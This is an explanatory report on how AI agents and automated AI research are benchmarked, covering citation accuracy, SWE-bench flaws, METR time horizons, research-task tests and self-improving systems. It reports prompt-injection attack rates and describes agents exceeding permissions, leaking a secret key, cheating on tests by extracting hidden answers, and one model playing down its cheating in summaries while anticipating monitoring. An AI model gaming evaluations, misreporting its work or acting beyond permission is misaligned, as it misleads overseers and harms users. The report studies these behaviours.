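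Which measure is more useful depends on whether a person will check the work. A draft of the expense claim with most of the fields filled in may save time if someone will check and complete it, but if nobody does, a wrong account code could hold up the whole claim. Most arguments about automating AI research concern unsupervised work, so full completion is the better guide there. The agents were also expensive by that measure. A run with Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed.

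Yuan and colleagues attribute most failures to agents losing track of the job and few to trouble with clicking or writing code. The agents forgot a stated requirement, missed a message that arrived partway through, or guessed when they should have asked. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors, although uncorrected errors compound over a long job. In the study's analysis of task length, no model finished a task estimated to take a person more than 163 minutes.

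The tasks that were hard for agents also included 44% of those that a person could do in under half an hour. In one of these, an advertisement kept moving around the screen, and its close button had changed position by the time the agent had looked at a screenshot and clicked. METR has found that the time a person needs for a software task predicts well whether an agent will succeed, but on these tasks it predicted success only partly. Difficulty with moving items on a screen probably matters less for AI research, which is mostly code and text.

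### Citations in research reports

Companies use the term "deep research" for agents that read many web pages and write a report with citations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that BrowseComp's method can't score such a report, because it contains many claims and has no single correct answer.

DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 test, gives agents 100 PhD-level research tasks. It scores the quality of each report and checks whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). At those rates, a report with 50 cited claims would have 11 bad citations if it came from OpenAI Deep Research and three if it came from Claude. Readers don't know which citations are bad, so every citation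 needs checking, even in the more accurate agent's report.

The same paper describes a newer test, DRACO, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of a product from the search company Perplexity. The weakest areas were citation quality, where the best system scored only 65%, and factual accuracy, where it scored 68%. DRACO uses a different grading scheme from the earlier test, so these scores don't show that agents have declined.

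*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) examined reports on financial investments and found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. In one case, an agent wrote that Britain's competition regulator had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. In another, the agent correctly reported that Synopsys had bought Ansys for $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. A program that only tests links would catch only the second error. *ReportBench* (2025) also found that agents invented links and got authors' names wrong.

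Citations can also go wrong when several agents share the work. The system in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a planner, several researcher agents that write one-page notes, and a list of verified web addresses. People checking its reports compare each sentence with all of these. Each researcher agent numbers its sources separately, so source 3 in one note may be different from source 3 in another. An agent that combined the notes carelessly could cite the wrong page for a true statement.

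*Autonomous Research Agents* finds that no current test traces a claim through its citation and supporting passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. An agent could therefore score well by accurately quoting an unreliable website. Some tests of professional work have become stricter about invented sources. IBTimes UK describes a legal test in which a made-up citation sets the whole submission's main score to zero. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passes this test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, but readers can't tell from that ratio how many submissions still fail.

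When an agent reviews earlier work for AI researchers, they have to open a paper to tell whether the agent's statements about it are true. The time spent checking reduces what they gain from the agent.

### Prompt injection and unauthorised actions

The tests above allow for web pages that contain errors, but not for malicious ones. Some pages contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides for an agent to find. These can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same prompt and has to work out which parts to follow.

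*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. The agents were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

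These rates come from participants who were deliberately trying to defeat the agents, so they don't measure the risk from an ordinary web page. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones, but a low rate per attempt still doesn't make an agent safe to leave alone with hostile material.

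Developers therefore try to limit what a successful attack can do. The Decoder reports that Google trains Gemini 3.5 Flash against such attacks and also offers business customers two safeguards. One prompts the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection. Confirmation limits the damage, but it requires the human supervision that an agent is supposed to reduce.

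Agents can also exceed their instructions even when no attacker is involved. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks, for example by extracting data directly from an application's internal state. One agent published a project's code along with a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio after noticing that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left. During tests in 2026, some agents acted on outside systems without permission, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

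## Tests of programming

Code is easier to score than a booking or a research report, because a program can run it and compare the result with the expected one. Programming is also most of what research engineers do, so these tests are more relevant to AI development than tests of web research are. However, the tests keep becoming too easy as agents improve.

### SWE-bench and its faults

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from the history of popular open-source Python software. Each problem starts with a real bug report that a programmer later resolved. The agent receives the report and the project's entire code from before the repair, and has to work out which files to edit. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these failed before the programmer's repair and passed afterwards, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after, so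 they show whether the agent has broken something else. A solution counts only if it passes both kinds.

In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI later had programmers remove unfair problems, leaving a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. According to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the top score on that set rose from 4.4% to around 72% in about a year. OpenAI's o3 model reached the higher score in December 2024. TIME attributes much of the rise to better harnesses.

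By early 2026 the best models were close to saturating SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI audited it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might call a new function by a name that the bug report never mentioned. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

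The two faults make each other worse. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have tests that can reject correct solutions. An agent that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score 84%. The real maximum is probably higher, because a faulty test still accepts some correct solutions. But an agent can also pass such a test by remembering the original repair, including the name of the function, so a few extra points near the top of the scale may come from memory. This casts little doubt on the earlier rise in scores, which is far too large for a few remembered repairs to explain and which faulty tests can only have reduced.

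Passing the tests is also a lower standard than programmers apply to each other. A brief news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that project maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean that about 40% of the solutions were ready to use. Maintainers would presumably reject some human solutions too, so the agents' disadvantage is smaller than this suggests. Someone still has to review the code, and Anthropic's engineers said their own work had begun to pile up at that stage.

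Terminal-Bench, a newer test, has taken over part of SWE-bench's role. It gives an agent a command line inside a sandbox and a job to finish, such as building an operating system's core from its source code. A program then checks the state of the machine, regardless of the steps the agent took. The jobs are more varied than bug repairs and include installing software, processing data and training small models. The public ranking lists pairs of a model and a harness, which is sensible because both affect the score.

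### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score on either test is hard to interpret because a rise from 70% to 80% could be a small improvement or a large one, depending on the problems. Once agents solve nearly all the problems, the test can no longer measure improvement. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it has a stated chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks time horizons for 50% and 80% chances of success.

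An agent with a horizon of ten hours may finish its work in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person does in a ten-hour day.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR starts with three collections of tasks: small software actions that take seconds, programming and security problems that take minutes or hours, and harder jobs in machine-learning research. It times skilled people doing the tasks, then runs each model about eight times on each task, which gives success rates for tasks of many lengths. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that an increase from one hour to two counts as much as an increase from ten hours to twenty.

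The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂(t/h))),

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, b is the slope and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is exactly one half. A larger b means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer.

Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55:

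| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the exponential term equals one quarter and log₂(t/h) is −1.386/0.6, or about −2.3. The task therefore has to be about a fifth as long as h. For 99% reliability, it would have to be about 200 times shorter than h, or three minutes.

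Models differ in how far their 80% horizon falls below their 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The second is less than a tenth of the first, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

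In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a simpler account, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, so errors compound as in the earlier 100-step example. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap for Opus 4.5 is much wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent that fails some short tasks nearly every time and manages some long ones easily will have a flatter curve than a constant error rate would predict.

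Ord credits METR's measure, the time a task takes a person, with putting very different tasks on one scale and producing a strikingly clear trend. But he also notes that some simple spatial problems are quick for people and hard for AI, and that AI can do some work very quickly that would take a person an extremely long time. Human time is a useful stand-in for difficulty on METR's tasks, but not for tasks in general.

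### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR has revised its time-horizon estimates twice in ways that affect the trend. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

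The table below lists the two sets of figures separately. Most of the corrected values are the rounded ones from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from METR's tracker.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon before the correction | 50% horizon after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
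| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |

How fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting year. METR's first study, in 2025, found a doubling every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After the correction, Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "roughly every four months".

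Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three, a four-month one by eight, and an 89-day one by 17. The correction probably accounts for little of the gap between the 89-day and four-month estimates. Lowering the last value in a two-year series by 20% removes only a third of a doubling out of about eight, which would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to roughly 93. The choice of models, dates and success level must matter more.

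Even the slower recent estimates of growth are faster than the trend since 2019, and the speed surprised people close to the work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. By March it had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative.

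The time horizon can rise faster even if ability doesn't, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks. How long a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A steadily improving model will cross this range quickly, because once it can solve the 5-minute tasks, it can also solve most of the 25-minute ones. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the range and o1 just beyond the top, so the tenfold rise in time horizon between them may overstate how much the models improved. The same effect may have steepened the trend since 2024, though it can't explain the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

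### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. There were far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and Cotra adds that METR had guessed, not measured, the human times for most of the long ones.

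A few lucky runs can double the estimate. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks and the test has almost no longer tasks. The 50% horizon is 13 hours if the slope of the model's curve is 0.6, and 20 hours if the slope is 0.3. If the true success rate at eight hours is 65% instead, the same slopes give 16 and 33 hours.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. That seems right based on this chart alone. The lower end of the interval is still above GPT-5, so the models were improving, but how fast is uncertain.

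Two months later, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and again warned about noise, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. That range makes the estimate almost meaningless. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In its June evaluation, METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

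An agent might attempt a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those four runs. If the curve relating success to task length has a slope of 0.6, moving from 30% to 70% on every task would multiply the horizon by seven. The effect can be larger where the curve is flatter and long tasks are scarce.

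None of the three ways of counting is quite fair. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the run assumes that agents cheat as often on tasks they could solve as on tasks they couldn't, but they plausibly cheat more when they are stuck. The lowest figure is the most relevant for somebody who wants to hand research to an agent, since a result obtained by tricking the scorer is no use to them. METR thinks the prompts in its harness can influence how often a model cheats, so some of the problem may lie in the test. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication.

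By September METR had widened its approach, using five difficult tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 could dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). The tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. On 20 November METR published an update to the time-horizon work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026); the rest of the title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and it finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

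Some higher figures are projections. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this from Anthropic's own capabilities index, without timing any agent on such tasks. The estimate assumes that the earlier relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds in a range where METR could no longer check it.

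### Tidy tasks and messy work

The original tasks are all tidy, which is a harder problem than the shortage of long ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone else. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in few tasks. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

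Witkin thinks these faults make the chart almost useless for judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This second objection matters more for the length of the horizons than for their trend. If METR's testers were consistently twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because the longest times are often guesses.

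METR had tried to address the first complaint in its 2025 study by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake was irreversible and whether the agent had to find out for itself what was wanted. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves, which is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the cleanest problems. However, no task had more than half of the 16 features, and a program could still score them all, so the study doesn't show whether the trend holds for messier work than METR tested.

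Because METR's tasks are scored automatically, they are also the kind on which reinforcement learning works best, as Ord points out. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling while the agents' judgement improved much more slowly.

The November update has some direct evidence on this, because METR included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is a more serious limitation, because designing evaluations is a regular part of AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who had long pressed for less tidy tests, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the outcome.

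Company data also suggest a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply. Some of that difference may come from how METR times tasks. Naam notes that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist who already knows the code might need as little as a tenth of the time. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could then take the specialist less than two. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, at least at 80% reliability, and that the unexplained part has been widening.

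## Tests of machine-learning research tasks

A training method can always be a little better, unlike a bug fix, which either works or doesn't. Most tests of AI research therefore give an agent a working program, some computing power and a time limit, and score how much the agent improves the program. The score means little without a reference, such as a skilled person's result on the same task.

### Agents against experts

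In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR set seven tasks of this kind for agents and people. One task was to speed up a training script without changing its results. Another was to write a fast kernel, a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared.

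With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they did best by making many short attempts and keeping the best one. If each half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, four attempts give a 34% chance and 16 give 81%. But repetition doesn't help if a single attempt has no chance of finding the solution. The experts kept learning about the problem and used what they learned in their later work.

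These results come from models from late 2024. METR later included the RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon measurements. Horizons of 12 hours or more suggest that agents have since passed the point where experts used to overtake them, though a horizon does not directly compare agents with experts on the same seven tasks.

### Reproducing papers

Researchers often begin by repeating somebody else's result. CORE-Bench, also from 2024, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to rerun the analysis. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time at first, and Anthropic reports that they were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Much of the work is getting unfamiliar software to run, which suits agents.

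PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is much harder because the agent doesn't get the original code. It has to read one of 20 machine-learning papers, write the software from scratch and run the experiments. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 tasks into 8,316 items that a language model could grade separately. The best agent in the first results, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the credit. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

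A more recent test suggests that agents have become much better at this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has agents reproduce biological AI models from published papers and compares the results with the published performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of that performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 83% can't be compared with the earlier 21%, because SecureBio's test had only six tasks and measures how well the reproduced model performs, whereas PaperBench gives credit for each part of the replication.

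In both kinds of test, someone has already shown that the idea works, so the agent does not have to decide whether it is worth trying. An agent that can reproduce a paper would still save time for researchers who want to build on it.

### Machine-learning competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from 2024, tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and compares their scores with those of the people who originally entered. The best agent in the first results, o1-preview with a harness designed for such contests, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the 75 competitions.

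By 2026 many of the original problems had become too easy or did little to distinguish between models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports safety tests of the model, describes a replacement, MLE-Bench Revised. It has 72 problems, including new ones from 2025 and 2026, and lets an agent see its score on the hidden test data up to three times. OpenAI now ranks each agent's solution against a range of strong solutions that it generated beforehand using a harness with extra computing power. This can distinguish between good agents, but the rank no longer shows how an agent compares with people.

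An agent under pressure to improve a score may also cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute built a variant called ImpossibleMLEBench to observe what agents do when told to aim for impossibly good scores. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of anticipating how the institute might monitor it. In its private reasoning, it often described its methods as cheating, but it then played them down in its summary for the user or left them out. A researcher who read only the summary could mistake the result for a real discovery and use more computing power to follow it up.

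### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

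Mythos Preview's code was therefore about 13 times as fast as the code a skilled person would write in a working day. Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair for the task as set. But the company doesn't give an upper limit for people, and someone with a week might get well beyond a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also warns against treating 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The script in the earlier example spent more than half of each step waiting for data, and removing the wait would make it 2.2 times as fast without any new idea about training. Code that specialists had already tuned would have little of this waste, and the same agent might speed it up by only a few per cent.

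OpenAI has a similar test with a very different result. In its NanoGPT test, an agent has one high-end chip and tries to train a small language model to a target accuracy as quickly as possible. The score is

(t₀ − t) / t₀,

where t₀ is the training time of the starting program and t is the agent's time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes 27.62% of the original time and is 3.6 times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69%, equivalent to a program about 1.1 times as fast, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, did slightly better at 14.5%.

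Some of the difference between 52 and 1.1 must come from the tasks. OpenAI's agents could change the training method as well as the code, but they had to reach the target accuracy, and any attempt slower than the starting program scored zero. The models also came from different companies. But the human results suggest that the starting code was a major reason. One skilled person could make Anthropic's program four times as fast in a day, while the best anyone had managed on OpenAI's was 3.6 times.

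Anthropic considers the comparison between models on the same code more informative than the multiple itself. Claude went from slightly below the human reference to far above it in under a year, which is strong evidence of rapid progress in optimising a program when every attempt produces a reliable measurement. The result is of little use for estimating how much faster Anthropic can train its next large model.

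### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines several research tests into what it calls an RSI Index, for recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Its system card describes five tests, and its announcement gives scores for four of them:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 50.0% | 50.8% | 68.3% |
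| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 22.4% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 9.69% |
| Improving an existing model by further training | 38.8% | 29.6% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 57.9% |

The missing score is for MLE-Bench Revised. Sol's four published scores average about 47%, which doesn't match its index, so the index must include something else or weight the tests unequally. It can't be a simple average of all five tests, because Luna would have needed about 105% on MLE-Bench Revised to reach its index of 41.9%. Luna, the smallest model in the family, has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5 despite lower scores on three of the four published tests.

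Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, points out that OpenAI has not published the complete tasks, the weights or the formula. The 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate or a measure of how close AI is to building its own successor. The 16.2-point rise does indicate that Sol is better than GPT-5.5 at the research tasks OpenAI selected, and all four published scores rose as well. OpenAI also describes the model as "accelerating internal research across the board", which a set of tests can't establish.

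The individual tests are more informative than the index. OpenAI judges that Sol performs strongly on kernels, where its score is more than double GPT-5.5's. The debugging test uses 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol solves only some of the difficult ones, and OpenAI concludes that research debugging is "not fully solved". Sol's higher percentage on debugging doesn't mean it is better at debugging than at kernels, because the two tests measure different things.

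Debugging an experiment is probably harder to automate than optimizing a kernel, because there may be no measurement to guide the search. An agent can tell that a kernel is slow by timing it. But a faulty experiment can run to the end and produce a plausible number, so the agent first has to suspect that something is wrong and then look through a lot of code for the cause. Unnoticed bugs waste computing power and can lead researchers to abandon a good idea.

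In the further-training test, the agent gets a model that has only been through pretraining, and has one chip and five hours to make it better at a particular skill, such as mathematics or programming. A score of 100% means matching the version that the model's developers trained to follow instructions. Sol achieved about half of that improvement on average. OpenAI found that its agents often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and that with more time to reason they sometimes optimised too closely for the test and got worse results.

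Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve quickly at particular kinds of optimisation without becoming equally good at every kind of algorithmic improvement. Self-improvement could then stall at the kinds AI does badly. OpenAI's results look consistent with that, although they cover only one company's models. In June, METR used its own tests and other results that OpenAI shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI used the same set of tests for GPT-6 Astra in September, but its launch announcement didn't include an RSI Index for the model.

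### The same question from outside

The *Vals RSI Index*, which the testing company Vals AI updated in October 2026, has a published set of tasks and references. Each agent works alone for 12 to 30 hours with a fixed amount of computing power. Two of the four tasks measure bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Starting point | Reference | Best agent |
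|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Train a small language model | 1.37 bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Improve a harness for an AI judge | 50% agreement with human graders | 93.6% | 81.5% |
| Improve a model at financial research | 35.4% | 59.4% | 44.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result on the first two tasks. On language-model training, it, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all beat a human result published in 2019. Their programs also trained in half an hour on one modern chip, whereas the human team had reported 175 hours on an older one. But the conditions were not matched, and the agents could use methods published since 2019. The best programs mainly combined and tuned known techniques.

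Improving a model at financial research was much harder. Only seven of the 27 agents improved the model they started with, while 18 made it worse and two made no difference. Claude Opus 5, one of the seven, found that the model left out a required setting in about 84% of its early calls to a search tool, and created training examples to correct this. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with improved instructions, which earned the fourth-best result.

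Running more experiments didn't reliably help either. On language-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the other models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth. Vals AI concludes that the agents were good at running experiments and correcting misleading measurements, but lacked the judgement to find more promising directions and pursue them hard. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in rank may be luck, but luck is less likely to explain the wide gap between results on tuning a training program and improving a finished model.

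### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It examined records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a point where the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work off course. Anthropic showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

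Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about 17 of the 129 moments. With a sample this small, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Even an unremarkable suggestion may look good beside a known mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

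The two figures allow a rough estimate of how Claude would do on an ordinary mix of decisions. If it won 64% of the comparisons when the researcher was about to go wrong and 20% when the researcher was about to do well, it would win 42% overall on an equal mix of the two. It would win half only if the researcher was about to go wrong in about 68% of all decisions. Real decisions don't divide so neatly into two groups, but researchers at a leading company are unlikely to go off course two-thirds of the time.

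Using Claude to judge Claude could also bias the results. Anthropic ran the second set partly to check for this, and the 20% shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer suggestions from its own kind of model. But hindsight could still have affected its judgments, because in both sets it knew where the researcher's choice had led, while nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. That knowledge counts against the researcher in the 129 detours and in the researcher's favour in the 127 strong moves, so it could explain part of the gap between 64% and 20%.

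A fairer test would take decisions at random, carry out both suggestions and have people compare the results without knowing which came from the model. Each comparison might require days of work and a good deal of computing power. Anthropic's version is more useful for comparing one Claude model with the next, because all the models are tested on the same moments and assessed by the same kind of judge. On that basis Claude's choices are getting better, though there is much less evidence for this than for its ability to speed up code.

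## Programs that rewrite their own code or weights

The agent in the training-script example tried changes, measured the results and kept only what worked. Several systems now repeat this procedure for days, and some of them use it to change their own code.

### Propose, test, keep

These systems all use roughly the same algorithm. It starts with a program *a* and a scorer *S*. A language model reads the program and the results so far, then writes a changed version, *a′*. The scorer tests the new version, and the system keeps it if

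S(a′) > S(a).

Otherwise the system goes back to *a*. The cycle repeats until the time or money runs out. Some systems store every working version instead of only the best one, because a version with a lower score may still lead to a better one later.

The algorithm can improve any program that has a score, so using it on AI software isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement. Judging a claim of recursive self-improvement requires knowing what the system may change, who scores the changes, whether the gains carry over to unseen tasks, and whether the improved system is better at making further improvements. The last question matters most for acceleration, because gains can compound only if each improved version takes over proposing changes and finds them faster than its predecessor did.

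### Improving a program outside the agent

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which two of the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program. The system uses a fast model to generate a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one to generate better ideas. It stores the scored programs in a database and includes the best ones in later prompts. The user typically supplies the scorer, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

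AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. A 1% saving is still valuable on an expensive training run, and AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Tuning a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which may matter more for the pace of research than these savings.

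AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster kernel helps build its successor. But training a model in 1% less time doesn't make the model better at proposing changes.

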